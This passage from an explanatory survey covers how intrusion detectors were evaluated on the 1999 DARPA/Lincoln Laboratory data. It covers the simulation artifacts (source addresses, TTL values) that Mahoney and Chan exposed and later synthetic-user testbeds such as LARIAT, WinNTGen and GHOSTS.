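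### How Lincoln Laboratory responded

Lincoln Laboratory does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but McHugh credits the team with acting on some of the comments that he and others made about the evaluation at a meeting in August 1999. After the 1999 test, the team asked participants to explain their missed attacks and false alarms. Many had missed attacks because they were concentrating on new techniques, as instructed, and had left out rules or services that they could easily add. They attributed the false alarms to normal variation in behavior and to overlap between harmless and malicious traffic, which McHugh feared might be much harder to fix.

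For 1999 the team also supplied a written security policy, so participants knew what the base prohibited. McHugh didn't consider the changes to the test setup substantial, and none of them involved comparing how detectors behaved on simulated and real traffic.

Lincoln's own staff, first Haines and colleagues and later Rossey and colleagues, listed almost the same limitations: a limited set of attacks, a simple network layout, a permissive security policy, few victim machines, low-volume background traffic and simple scoring. They conceded several of McHugh's points but didn't mention the missing comparison, and they still called the background traffic realistic in both papers. Lincoln's plan to run a few of the best detectors on live traffic would have come close to providing that comparison, but neither list includes a result from it.

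Lippmann, Haines and Marc Zissman of the Lincoln team also helped write the 2003 overview by Mell and colleagues, which found no rigorous way to test an IDS.

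## How could a detector that reads one byte rival the best systems?

McHugh worked from published papers, so he could identify what Lincoln Laboratory had left unproven but could not show that the simulated traffic had misled a particular detector. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, examined the packets and found several detectors that it had misled, including their own. They had built four anomaly detectors at the Florida Institute of Technology and tested them on the 1999 data, and some of the detections made no sense to them. For example, attacks on public web servers set off alarms because the visitor's address was new, although public web servers get new visitors all the time. To find out how well a detector could do because of such accidents, they wrote one that "could not possibly work".

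### One byte per connection

The Simple Anomaly Detector, or SAD, examines only packets that request a TCP connection to a machine on the base. It reads one byte from each packet, at a fixed position the user picks beforehand. During training, SAD records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur. During the test, it raises an alarm at any value that did not occur in training, unless another new value appeared in the previous 60 seconds. It keeps no counts and ignores the rest of the connection, including anything the attacker types.

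They chose positions using only data that the 1999 participants had in advance. They trained SAD on the first week, which had no attacks, and ran it on the second, which had 43 labeled attacks. They kept every position that caught at least one attack for every 10 false alarms. Then they trained SAD again on the third week and ran it on the two test weeks. The packets recorded inside the base contain evidence of 177 of the 201 attacks in those weeks.

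SAD did best with the third byte of the source address, finding 79 of the 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The 1999 rules allowed 100 false alarms over the two weeks. At that limit, the top four systems had found 40% to 55% of the attacks within their scope (85 of 169, 81 of 173, 41 of 102 and 15 of 27).

This comparison is a little unfair to the 1999 participants, who didn't know where the attacks were. Mahoney and Chan did, and they scored SAD with their own program. Choosing the best byte after the test also makes the result look better, though not by much. On the second week's attacks, the fourth byte of the address did slightly better than the third, with 17 detections and 14 false alarms compared with 16 detections and 15 false alarms. A participant who chose the fourth byte on that basis would have detected 71 attacks in the test, or 40%, with 16 false alarms.

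A score of 45% on this data doesn't by itself show that a detector is good at finding attacks, but SAD's score doesn't prove that the top systems of 1999 relied on the same accidents. The best ones generally combined signatures with anomaly detection and read host logs as well as packets, and nobody reran them for this experiment.

### Twenty-nine visitors

An internet address consists of four bytes, written as four numbers, so the third byte of 172.16.112.50 is 112. In the two attack-free weeks, the 50,650 requests to open a connection to the base came from just 29 addresses. The thousands of simulated web servers on the outside don't count toward the 29 because they only answered connections.

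Twenty-nine addresses can supply at most 29 values of the third byte, leaving at least 227 of the 256 unused. If an attacker picks a new address at random, the probability that its third byte is an unused value is at least 227/256, or about 89%. SAD was recognizing unfamiliar addresses, and hardly any harmless traffic on the base came from such addresses.

A new address is a fair reason for suspicion in some attacks, such as password guessing on a service where staff normally log in from known machines. But SAD also used it to detect attacks on public web, mail and name servers, and on file transfer accounts open to anyone. Real attackers may well come from new addresses too, but Mahoney and Chan point out that this hardly helps to identify them when so many harmless visitors do the same.

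### One router further away

Another artifact involves the time-to-live field, or TTL, a one-byte counter in the header of every packet. The sender sets it to a starting value, often 64, 128 or 255, and each router that forwards the packet lowers it by one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so a lost packet can't circle forever. A recorded packet's TTL is therefore a good indication of how many routers it has passed through.

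Mahoney and Chan (2001) had come across the problem while testing PHAD, a detector that checks packet headers for unusual values. Many attack packets had a TTL of 253 or 126, and neither value occurred in the training data. They thought the most likely reason was that the attacks came from a real machine two hops from the sniffer, while every other machine was at most one hop away. This fits Lincoln's practice of launching most of the 1999 attacks from one dedicated machine that took on different addresses.

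Suppose the background generator and the attack machine both pose as the same outside workstation and send packets with a starting TTL of 255. The background packet passes one router and arrives with 254, while the attack packet passes two and arrives with 253. With a starting value of 128, they would arrive with 127 and 126. The source addresses are identical, but the TTLs differ because the packets came from different physical machines. A detector that raises an alarm at 253 has learned how the laboratory connected its equipment. On the real internet, harmless traffic crosses varying numbers of routers, and an attacker has no reason to be exactly one router further away.

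The 2003 report lists seven otherwise unrelated attacks with these values: back, dosnuke, neptune, netbus, netcat, ntinfoscan and queso. In the 2001 test, the TTL accounted for 33 of PHAD's detections, spread over 19 types of attack. Eight of these detections were port scans with values between 36 and 52. The TTL also accounted for 20 false alarms, all at 126 or 253, so some harmless packets carried these values too. When Mahoney and Chan removed the field, PHAD's detections fell from 72 to 54.

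The artifact was less consistent than some later accounts suggest. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, wrote that "all the malicious packets had a TTL of 126 or 253", but SAD's results contradict this. SAD found 79 attacks using the third address byte, but only 24, with 4 false alarms, using the TTL of the same packets. If every attack packet had carried one of those two values, the TTL version should have done at least as well. *KDD Cup 1999*, a page by the German cyber defense group FKIE-CAD, more carefully describes attack traffic as often distinguishable by TTL alone.

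### Simulated against real traffic

They recorded traffic at the main server of their computer science department, which hosted several thousand web pages, to see what the simulation lacked. They made 50 recordings of two million packets each, on weekdays over ten weeks in late 2002. Then they counted how many different values each feature took in these recordings and in the two attack-free weeks from Lincoln.

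| Different values of | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Client addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| TTL | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender is ready to receive) | 7 | 523 |
| First four bytes of TCP options | 1 | 103 |
| Browser identifiers in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Host names in the basic mail greeting | 3 | 1,839 |
| Versions of the SSH remote login program | 1 | 32 |

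Sample size can't explain the differences. The real sample was larger for most of these features, with about four times as many connection requests and five times as many web requests. For mail, though, the simulated sample was larger, with 18,241 requests against 12,911, and it still had only three host names.

How fast new values appear matters even more for anomaly detection than how many there are. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic, and only one was new in the second half. In the real traffic, 53% of the addresses first appeared in the second half of the data, and 45% opened only one connection. A detector that raised an alarm at every new address would have raised about 13,200 false alarms in that half, or roughly 1,100 a day, given that the recordings cover 579 hours in all.

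The real traffic also contained the harmless junk that McHugh had found missing from the simulation. About 0.45% of packets were fragments, and about 0.02% of TCP packets had a wrong checksum, which receivers use to detect damaged data. Some web clients misspelled "Connection" with three n's. Others spelled "Referrer" correctly, where web software normally uses a misspelling. About 3% of mail sessions skipped the usual opening greeting. In Lincoln's data, the only sessions without a greeting belonged to two attacks, mailbomb and sendmail. A detector could catch both by flagging sessions without a greeting, although the greeting has nothing to do with either attack and an attacker could easily add it.

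Lincoln reported splitting some normal sessions into fragments in 1999, but the two attack-free weeks contain no fragments. In the test weeks, PHAD raised false alarms on packets split so finely that even the TCP header was in pieces, and no listed attack accounted for them. Lincoln may have put its fragments only in the test data, where a detector trained on the attack-free weeks would flag them as anomalous.

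Another version of the report, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (2003), tests where the uniformity came from. The simulated Solaris machine and the real Solaris server opened connections almost identically, each using a single TTL and a single set of TCP options. They differed only in their incoming traffic, which combines many senders. In a smaller sample, incoming traffic had 7 different TTL values in the simulation and 65 at the real server.

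The timing of the packets didn't seem to be the problem either. Mahoney and Chan estimated the Hurst parameter, which measures how slowly bursts even out when one counts packets over longer intervals. It is 0.5 for independent arrivals and 1 for traffic equally bursty at every scale. They write that the simulated values were similar to or higher than the real ones for most types of packet. For incoming connection requests, they were slightly lower, ranging from 0.59 to 0.69 in a simulated sample and from 0.67 to 0.75 in a real one.

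They concluded that each simulated source was probably realistic but that there were too few of them. This is plausible, because each of Lincoln's gateway machines simulated hundreds or thousands of computers but ran only one operating system, which filled in the headers in one way.

The gaps in the table depend on the server that supplied the real traffic. It was a public web server, and four of its five most common browser identifiers belonged to programs that index or archive the web. An Air Force base would have had a different mix of visitors. The recordings also date from about three years after the simulation, when web software had become more varied, and a firewall had already blocked some traffic. So 24,924 isn't the number of addresses that Lincoln should have simulated. Even so, two weeks without any one-time visitors would be very odd for a site with public web and mail servers.

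### Mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan thought it impractical to simulate internet traffic accurately, but they considered most of the simulated attacks sound. (One exception was smurf, a flood that Lincoln simulated with incorrect checksums.) They therefore kept the labeled attacks and added real traffic to the background. Their program shifts the timestamps of the real packets so that one hour of real traffic coincides with each hour of simulated traffic. They then train the detector on one mixture and test it on another.

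They left the simulated background in place, and a little set theory shows why it does no harm. Let S be the set of values that a feature has taken so far in the simulated traffic, and R the set of values it has taken in the real traffic. A detector that watches both has seen every value that occurred in either, so its set M is the union of the two:

M = S ∪ R

The size of M is at least that of the larger set and at most the sum of both:

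max(|S|, |R|) ≤ |M| ≤ |S| + |R|

A mixture of 29 simulated and 24,924 real addresses has between 24,924 and 24,953 distinct addresses, about as many as the real traffic alone. The same is true throughout the recording, so new values also keep appearing at about the real rate. Once a harmless real packet with a TTL of 253 has appeared in training, an attack packet with that TTL no longer stands out.

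The method fails where there is no real traffic to mix in, because if R is empty, M equals S and the artifact stays. The department server had no telnet traffic and very little ordinary file transfer, so mixing couldn't correct those parts of the simulation. All of its incoming packets also went to one destination address, compared with 16 in the simulation.

The method also fails if a detector handles the two kinds of traffic separately. Suppose it learns that connections to Lincoln's Solaris machine come only from certain addresses. Real packets addressed to another server would never violate that rule. Testers therefore have to study each detector and adjust its rules or the real packets before the test. For SPADE, a detector from Silicon Defense, the researchers gave each real packet the address of one of Lincoln's four victim machines, chosen at random.

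### What the detectors still found

In the mixed traffic, SAD found no attacks with the third address byte. It also raised no false alarms, presumably because real visitors had already used all 256 values during training. With the first address byte, it found four attacks, all of them neptune, a flood whose forged source addresses came from an unassigned range that no real visitor had used. With the TTL, its detections fell from 24 to 5 and its false alarms rose from 4 to 43.

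Mahoney and Chan also tested SPADE and four detectors of their own. SPADE looks for rare combinations of addresses and ports (the numbers that identify services on a machine). PHAD checks packet headers, this time without the TTL. NETAD examines the first bytes of common types of packet. ALAD and LERAD examine whole connections. ALAD uses fixed rules, while LERAD learns rules such as "if the connection goes to the web server, the first word is GET".

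LERAD gives each broken rule this score:

score = t × n / r

Here t is the time since the rule was last broken, n is the number of training examples to which the rule applied, and r is the number of different values in those examples. If the training sequence is A, A, B, B, B and a new value C follows, the last new value was the first B, three steps earlier, so the score is 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5. A new value F would score only 1 × 5 / 5 = 1 after the training sequence A, B, C, D, E. A new value therefore scores high if values have been few and stable, which describes Lincoln's simulated traffic very well.

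They then judged whether each detection had a legitimate reason. A new source address was a legitimate reason if the attack forged it or targeted a service that requires a login, but not if the target was a public web server. Unusual contents were a legitimate reason for detecting attacks on servers, and unusual destination ports were one for detecting scans. No reason was legitimate for user-to-root attacks, because network packets shouldn't reveal them. The table shows detections at 100 false alarms, or 200 for SPADE.

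| Detector | Found in simulated traffic | Judged legitimate | Found in mixed traffic | Judged legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, using source addresses | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 (61%) | 23 | 19 (83%) |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 (34%) | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 (56%) | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 (48%) | 41 | 27 (66%) |

The source address, rather than the extra traffic, seems to be why detection got worse when real traffic was mixed in. The evidence comes from small numbers of detections by SPADE, whose user can choose which features it combines. With source addresses, it went from 6 detections to 1 or 2, depending on which weeks of real traffic were mixed in. In its default setting, which ignores source addresses, it went from 8 to between 7 and 9.

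SPADE also shows how generous the 1999 scoring was. In one of its other settings, it got credit for six attacks in the simulated traffic. Five of them had sent no connection requests, the only packets SPADE reads, so it got credit for those only because its alarms named the right machine at the right time.

LERAD lost 57 detections in the mixed traffic, of which 33 were suspect and 24 had seemed legitimate. The source address was the main reason for 26 of its detections in the simulated traffic and for none in the mixed traffic. LERAD tests its rules on the last part of the training data and discards any that raise an alarm there. It discarded 10% to 20% of them with the simulated traffic but about half with the mixed traffic, where real web and mail clients broke some sensible rules about how such clients behave.

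The five remaining suspect detections all depended on the destination address, which mixing couldn't make more varied. Mahoney and Chan acknowledge that their rules for separating legitimate from suspect detections are somewhat subjective, and they wrote them after identifying the source address as an artifact. LERAD's detections of mailbomb and sendmail in the simulated traffic count as legitimate because they rest on the contents of the connection. But these are the two attacks that stood out because they lacked a greeting, so an artifact may have helped there too.

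Other choices probably made the detectors look worse than they were. The real recordings kept only the first 200 bytes of each packet, so LERAD had to work with shortened and filtered connections throughout to treat both kinds of traffic alike. This reduced its detections from about 114 to 87 before any mixing. The real traffic also contained its own attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests, some of which probed for a back door left by the Code Red worm. A detector that trains on such requests learns to accept them and may then miss similar attacks in the test.

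### The revised claims

Mahoney (2002), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes*, reported that NETAD detected 132 of 185 attacks in the 1999 data. Mahoney (2003), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks*, reported that his best system detected 75% of new attacks by unauthorized users at 10 false alarms a day, but called the figure misleading. For the university's network, he expected about 30%, or 47% if the staff would accept 50 false alarms a day, and he based both estimates on the same server.

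Other researchers can't repeat the mixed test exactly. Mahoney published the mixing program but had to withhold the real traffic for privacy reasons, which had also led Lincoln to simulate a base. Anyone with access to a network can mix in their own recordings, but different groups will then be testing against different background traffic.

The experiment covered only the packets recorded inside the base in 1999. Mahoney and Chan expected the 1998 data to have the same faults, since Lincoln had generated it the same way, but they didn't test it. They didn't claim that the host logs had these faults, because real operating systems and programs had produced those logs. They also thought the artifacts might have little effect on signature detectors, which don't learn what is normal.

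Brugger came to a similar view of signature detectors after running one, Snort, on the Lincoln data. He found that its detection rate was still informative but its false alarms were meaningless. He wrote that by 2007 security researchers had largely abandoned the data, and that several had told him they would reject any paper based on it alone. Data mining researchers were still publishing results on the KDD Cup version, and he urged them to stop.

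## How did LARIAT turn the testbed into a reusable tool?

The 1998 and 1999 evaluations gave researchers fixed recordings. Because a recording can't react, it can't properly test a detector that responds to an attack by blocking connections. In 2002, Rossey and colleagues described Lincoln Laboratory's replacement, the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed, or LARIAT. It ran synthetic users and attacks live on an emulated network, and other organizations could install it.

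LARIAT was also meant to save work. Lincoln had needed about four months to get good results from each new detector, including the time to learn the system, make it run on recorded data and translate its output. Some of LARIAT's design choices affect the artifacts that Mahoney and Chan found in the 1999 data, although it came out a year before their analysis and so wasn't a response to it.

### One run, start to finish

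A control program called the director manages each test from a web browser. A run has eight steps, and the experimenter only has to do the first:

1. The experimenter selects the background traffic, the attacks and the length of the test.
2. The director checks that it can reach the machines and services.
3. It resets user accounts, clears old logs and stops leftover programs.
4. It sends each machine its settings.
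5. The machines set up whatever the test requires, such as a file server that accepts anonymous visitors. They also write and schedule a script for each user session and attack.
6. The traffic and attacks run while logging programs record them.
7. LARIAT searches the attackers' logs and the victim machines for evidence that each attack worked.
8. Cleanup scripts undo the damage, which can mean replacing one file or restoring a whole disk.

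The resets make runs comparable. If an attack left a secret account on a server and nobody removed it, the next detector would be tested on a slightly different network.

The abstract of the 2002 paper says that LARIAT also scores detectors, but the body lists scoring as a future feature. Each vendor had its own alarm format, so LARIAT could store the alarms but not interpret them. Someone still had to compare them with the list of verified attacks.

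LARIAT can link attacks into longer break-ins. In one of its six scenarios, the attacker breaks into a web server, installs a program that captures passwords, uses a stolen password to enter a Solaris server and copies all the mail there. Each step of an attack has a description of what it requires and provides. If a scan fails to find the firewall, for example, LARIAT skips any later step that depends on the result.

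### From a traffic profile to typed commands

A traffic profile gives the number of sessions of each service expected to start in each 15-minute interval of the day. Lincoln based its profiles on traffic recorded at a US military base. An experimenter can change the numbers for one service, or multiply all of them by the same factor to make the network busier without changing the mix of services.

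Here is an invented example. Suppose the profile gives 12 telnet sessions between 10:00 and 10:15, and the experimenter sets the multiplier to 1.5:

expected sessions = 12 × 1.5 = 18

That is one session every 50 seconds on average. If sessions start independently, as web sessions did in the 1999 simulation, the standard deviation of the count is √18, or about 4, so 14 or 22 sessions would not be unusual.

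The type of user determines what happens in a session. LARIAT again has models of managers, programmers, secretaries and system administrators, and Rossey and colleagues chart how often five simulated programmers use each command. A very simple programmer might look like this:

| Command | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| List files | 40% | 0.00–0.40 |
| Change directory | 25% | 0.40–0.65 |
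| Edit a file | 20% | 0.65–0.85 |
| Compile a program | 10% | 0.85–0.95 |
| Log out | 5% | 0.95–1.00 |

If the software draws the random numbers 0.52, 0.17, 0.71 and 0.90, the simulated programmer changes directory, lists the files there, edits one and compiles it. An Expect script types each command, with a random delay between characters. The session ends at the first draw above 0.95, after 20 commands on average. The programmer is as likely to compile after listing files as after editing one, because each draw is independent of the previous ones.

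In *WinNTGen* (2003), an MIT master's thesis, LARIAT developer Boothe-Rabek points out that LARIAT writes these scripts before the run starts, so its simulated users can't adapt when part of the network fails. If a telnet server goes down, the scripts keep trying to reach it. Boothe-Rabek also writes that each LARIAT session produces mainly one kind of traffic, whereas a session in the earlier evaluations might have included a login, a file transfer and several network tools. This gives the experimenter finer control over the traffic mix but makes each simulated user's work more monotonous.

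### More traffic with the same headers

One LARIAT traffic generator can run about 500 user sessions at once, and three can saturate a 100-megabit network. That capacity is about 250 times the average rate in the 1999 data, which Rossey and colleagues put at 400 kilobits a second. However, the daily volume that Lincoln had reported for 1999 works out to only about 42 kilobits a second. Either the two figures cover different traffic or one of them is wrong. By either figure, LARIAT could far exceed the traffic volumes that McHugh had considered too low.

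LARIAT could generate more sessions without making the traffic more varied. Each traffic generator simulated many computers, as the gateways had in 1998, and all the generators could run identical software with identical settings. Adding a generator therefore added users and addresses, but the new machine filled in packet headers the same way as the others. LARIAT thus kept what Mahoney and Chan considered the likely cause of the uniform 1999 traffic.

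In the smallest LARIAT installation, the outside generator had about 30 addresses, close to the 29 client addresses in the attack-free data of 1999. An experimenter could configure more, but anyone who used the small setup unchanged would have had the same shortage of client addresses.

Attackers should have stood out less in LARIAT than in 1999. LARIAT lets an attacker use an address that also belongs to a harmless simulated user, so a detector that raises an alarm at every new address may miss the attack. In the smallest setup, the attacker also shared a machine with the outside traffic generator, so attack packets would pass through the same routers as harmless ones. That should remove the difference in the time-to-live field, though it could return if an experimenter put the attacker on a separate machine one router further away. Rossey and colleagues don't report checking whether addresses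 or time-to-live values still distinguished attacks from harmless traffic.

### Keeping the controls out of the traffic

Messages that control a test can also reveal an attack. Suppose the director sent a "start" message to the attacking machine just before each attack. If the sniffer captured these messages, a detector could find every attack by looking only for them.

LARIAT avoids this by sending the instructions before the traffic starts. Every machine involved in an attack receives a file that specifies which attacks to launch, against which addresses and when. A start time can be fixed, such as 1:34 p.m. on the fourth day, or relative to another event in the test, such as seven minutes after it. The attack programs save what they find in the file during the run so that later steps can use it. The director collects the file afterward.

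This covers the attack instructions but not all communication with the director. The experimenter can watch the test live, and Boothe-Rabek warns that the messages needed for live viewing may interfere with the test. In one published setup, the director's screen ran on the Windows 2000 server inside the simulated base. That server was also an attack target, so control messages would have mixed with the traffic of a machine the detector was supposed to protect.

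LARIAT's checks on whether an attack worked may also introduce artifacts. They can run at a set interval after each attack instead of at the end of the test. If a check adds entries to the victim's host logs, a detector that reads those logs could learn to recognize the check. LARIAT also ran attacks from prepared scripts, so a repeated attack could look much the same every time. Boothe-Rabek mentions Thor, a later system that built on LARIAT and could vary individual attacks.

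### One Windows machine for each user

Commercial detector vendors told Lincoln that its tests had too little traffic, especially from Windows. In the 1999 evaluation, the harmless Windows traffic came from telnet sessions opened by simulated Linux users, a script that browsed web pages in Netscape, and a person doing administrative work. It included little of the traffic that Windows machines exchange when they share files or check a login. Boothe-Rabek wrote WinNTGen to add this kind of traffic to LARIAT.

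The first plan was to make one Windows machine appear to be many, as the Linux generators did. Boothe-Rabek tried intercepting each program's network requests and giving different programs different addresses. This missed the traffic that the Windows kernel sends directly, including file sharing. Some Windows protocols would also have revealed to other machines that the machine had several addresses.

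The next plan was to rewrite packets inside the operating system, but a Windows packet can identify its sender in more places than the address field. Kerberos, a system Windows uses to check logins, puts the client's network address inside a ticket encrypted with the server's key, so software on the client can't change it. Boothe-Rabek gave up on sharing machines and assigned each simulated user its own Windows computer, which could be a virtual machine.

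| | LARIAT's Linux generators | WinNTGen |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the user models | Recorded network traffic | Recorded actions in applications |
| When the software chooses actions | Before the run | During the run |
| Work in one session | Mainly one service | Several applications in turn |
| Capacity of one machine | About 500 sessions at once | One user |

WinNTGen enters a name and password in the normal Windows login window. It then operates Internet Explorer, Outlook and the Windows file browser. When a simulated user opens a shortcut to a shared folder for the first time, Windows itself looks up the server's name, proves the user's identity and fetches the list of files.

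### Seven people's browsing habits

Boothe-Rabek recorded seven members of Lincoln's information assurance group for a week as they browsed the web and shared folders. Boothe-Rabek modeled each activity as a state machine, a set of possible actions with a probability and a waiting time for each move from one action to the next. These probabilities and waiting times came from the recordings.

After following a link, the recorded users followed another about 50% of the time, went back 25% of the time, and opened a page some other way, such as by typing its address, about 20% of the time. They closed the browser 5% of the time and chose a saved favorite 1% of the time. These figures come from nearly 2,100 recorded moves by only seven people, all of whom worked in security. In the model, the next action depends only on the current one, so a simulated user who has followed ten links is no more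 likely to stop than one who has followed a single link.

The pauses between actions needed more than the exponential distribution that Lincoln had used for web browsing in 1999. Most real pauses were short, but some lasted many minutes. Boothe-Rabek therefore combined an exponential distribution for short pauses with a Pareto distribution, which makes very long ones much more common:

probability that a pause lasts at most t = 1 − e^(−t/λ), for t up to b

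probability that a pause lasts at most t = 1 − (β/t)^α, for t above b

Here b is the breakpoint between the two distributions, and the other letters are constants fitted to the recordings. For the pause between two links, the thesis gives b = 10 seconds, λ = 10.99, β = 6.29 and α = 1.1. With these values, nearly 5% of pauses last longer than 100 seconds, compared with about 1 in 9,000 with the exponential part alone.

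The two formulas give different values at the 10-second breakpoint. The first puts about 60% of pauses below 10 seconds, which matches how Boothe-Rabek chose the breakpoint, but the second puts only 40% there. A program that drew random pauses by inverting these formulas would never produce one between 10 and about 14.5 seconds. Whether WinNTGen had this gap depends on how it drew its values. If it did, a detector of unusual timing could learn this artifact of the simulation.

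Other parts of the model were not based on recordings. Boothe-Rabek chose the working hours, 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m., arbitrarily, and experimenters chose how often each Outlook action should occur. In the thesis's example, a user checks mail 20 times a minute and sends four messages a minute, which might be useful for testing a mail server's capacity but doesn't resemble office work.

### How close was the traffic to a person's?

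To test WinNTGen, Boothe-Rabek recorded the packets from a simulated login and a person's login on the same small network. The two recordings contained effectively the same Windows traffic, though packets from overlapping tasks appeared in a different order. This was expected because the login software couldn't distinguish a simulated login from a person's.

The recording of the simulated login also contained five packets from the LARIAT director. An evaluator could easily filter them out, but if they were left in, a detector could use them to distinguish a synthetic user's login from an intruder's, which wouldn't have such packets nearby.

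For the applications, Boothe-Rabek ran WinNTGen for four hours and picked a segment of traffic for each program. Clicking a link produced a burst of packets as the browser fetched the page and its images, and Outlook produced packets when it checked for new mail, without any action by the user. Boothe-Rabek writes that a person repeated the same actions for comparison, but the charts for the applications show only the simulated user's traffic.

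WinNTGen's mail traffic came from a real application, but it was already known to differ from a person's. WinNTGen looked up a recipient, wrote a message and sent it in under a second, faster than anyone could by hand. A person would pause between these steps, and typing the address would cause additional traffic as Outlook suggested names.

Boothe-Rabek didn't compare the simulated users' choices with those of real users, reasoning that the models weren't meant to predict behavior. The tests didn't include a detector either. The tests support the claim that real Windows programs produce realistic packets when software operates them, but they provide little evidence about whether the simulated users would cause the same false alarms as a working office.

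### From traffic generator to cyber range

Wright and colleagues, including Boothe-Rabek, Rossey and Timothy Braje, continued this work in *Generating Client Workloads and High-Fidelity Network Traffic for Controllable, Repeatable Experiments in Computer Security* (2010). Braje led the development of Lincoln's new range tools from 2009 to 2015. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) cites the 2010 paper in support of using real applications in attack exercises. A simulated user with a real browser can click a malicious link, and the attacker can then use that desktop to reach other machines. A packet generator can't open an infected file, though it can imitate web traffic.

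Braje describes a redesigned LARIAT that separates the choice of what a synthetic user does from the software that operates each application. A developer can combine small tasks into larger ones, such as searching the web for facts on a topic and putting them into a Word document. Unlike the 2002 scripts, the synthetic users can also react to failures, for example by switching to webmail if the mail server is down.

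Lincoln built K0ALA for applications that have no interface for other programs to control them. It watches an image of the screen, finds the right button or text box, and sends mouse movements and keystrokes. The first letters of the name stand for "KVM-based 0 Artifact"; a KVM is a device that connects to a computer's keyboard, video and mouse. K0ALA runs on another machine, so the desktop doesn't need a LARIAT program to click the buttons. This could matter in a test of stealth, because an intruder who found such a program would know the user was simulated.

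Other tools took over setting up the machines and generating attacks. ALIVE builds the virtual machines, installs their software and creates user accounts and mailboxes. It shares a description of the network with the traffic generator so that both work with the same layout. The Lincoln Laboratory Attack Framework generates coordinated automatic attacks, which human attackers can use as cover when testing their own stealth.

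The redesigned LARIAT needed more communication during a run because it was larger. Each simulated user regularly reports to a server whether it has the right settings and is running correctly. Operators need these reports to manage thousands of users, but the reports could become an artifact if they share a network with the traffic under test. Braje doesn't say in the article whether they do.

Services outside the desktop were also only partly realistic. Lincoln still used copied web pages, now from tens of thousands of sites, and refreshed them occasionally. It couldn't copy a service such as Gmail, so simulated users logged in to a different mail program under Gmail's name. Braje acknowledges that the packets don't exactly match Gmail's, but considers the interaction similar enough for most tests.

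### Who used it

By 2002, four sites were using LARIAT. One was Lincoln itself, two studied data mining for intrusion detection, and the fourth tested security products before its organization bought them. The fourth site connected LARIAT to a copy of its own network and used it to measure how many connections several firewalls could handle. LARIAT was mostly limited to the US military, with exceptions for some academic groups. This made it harder for independent researchers to examine its traffic the way Mahoney and Chan examined the public 1999 data.

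MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, ran its own copy of LARIAT for a study published in 2011. *Cyber Threats’ Impact on Mission (CyTIM)*, by James, Kraunelis and colleagues, examined how an attack on a router would delay work at a military-style operations center. With help from Lincoln staff, the team used LARIAT to supply background traffic for 24 hours. One simulated user browsed the web on Windows, and 180 others on two Linux machines exchanged files with a single server.

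The attack delayed tasks by 2 to 8 hours when the center's simulated analysts used chat, and by 4 to 12 hours when they used email. Simple background traffic may have been enough to measure those delays, because the study didn't test a detector. It would be a poor substitute for real office traffic in a test of stealth. LARIAT could simulate Windows users by then, but almost every user in this network did the same thing.

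The latest documented use of LARIAT by name appears to be an exercise that Braje described in 2016. Members of US Cyber Command's Cyber Protection Teams, which defend government and company networks, searched for traces of human and simulated attackers. A chart from one day shows that simulated users uploaded many images to a social networking site at first, but uploads fell sharply after about an hour. Successful visits to websites dropped later in the day, and Braje suggests that an overloaded server or a badly configured router was the cause. Such problems can change the background traffic during a test even when the user models stay the same.

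### Does SimSpace descend from LARIAT?

Braje reports that Lincoln had recently licensed LARIAT for commercial use to SimSpace, a company that sells cyber ranges. According to SimSpace's *Cyber Readiness, Evolved* page, former Cyber Command and Lincoln staff founded the company in 2015. One of them was Lee Rossey, the first author of the 2002 LARIAT paper and now SimSpace's chief technology officer. He had led LARIAT's deployment at Lincoln, according to SimSpace's *Lee Rossey* page.

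SimSpace still offers simulated user activity and network traffic as part of its range platform. In its *IARPA SoURCE CODE Lightning Talk* (2023), the company claimed Cyber Command as a user of the platform and listed projects at DARPA and IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, among its testbeds. These are the company's own statements, and they don't show how much of the current software comes from LARIAT.

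## How do later systems decide what a simulated person does next?

LARIAT's first simulated users picked each command at random, regardless of the commands before it. Later systems follow a written schedule, draw actions from a model of recorded behavior, or have a language model choose them. All of them can operate the same browsers and mail programs, so a click produces much the same packets and log entries whichever method is used. The methods differ in the order and timing of clicks, the text the simulated users write, and what happens when something goes wrong.

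### GHOSTS and the written schedule

GHOSTS, an open-source system for running synthetic users, comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018) describe the original design in *GHOSTS in the Machine*. They built it for exercises where military teams practice defending a network, and they wanted participants to be unable to tell software-controlled activity from a person's. They call a simulated person a non-player character, a term from games. When considering a feature, they asked whether the result would look reasonable to someone watching over the user's shoulder.

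According to the documentation page of the Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, each simulated user's machine runs a client program, and a central server manages the clients. Each client follows a timeline, a list of tasks with start times and durations. For each type of task, the client has a handler that carries it out by operating the relevant application.

In 2018, GHOSTS could browse the web, run terminal commands, exchange email and create office documents. The Software Engineering Institute's version 9 overview, *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, lists more than 27 handlers for the Windows client and more than 38 for a newer client that also runs on Linux and macOS.

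GHOSTS operates the installed browser instead of fetching web pages with a short program, because Updyke and colleagues expected participants to notice any shortcut. This makes handlers harder to write, since some applications give other programs only limited control. Unlike Lincoln Laboratory's K0ALA, the GHOSTS client runs on the desktop itself, where an intruder could find it.

Updyke and colleagues write that activity traces back to the simulated person's account and not to the client. This is true of records that list only the account. Some host logs also record which program started which, and those could show that the client started the browser.

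### One timeline through a morning

Here is an invented timeline for an office worker, using kinds of task that GHOSTS supports:

| Start | Handler | Task | Pause after each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Email | Send messages to listed colleagues | 2–10 minutes |
| 8:50 | Browser | Open random pages from a list | 1–4 minutes |
| 9:45 | Word processor | Create documents on a shared drive | 15–30 minutes |
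| 10:45 | None | Wait | |
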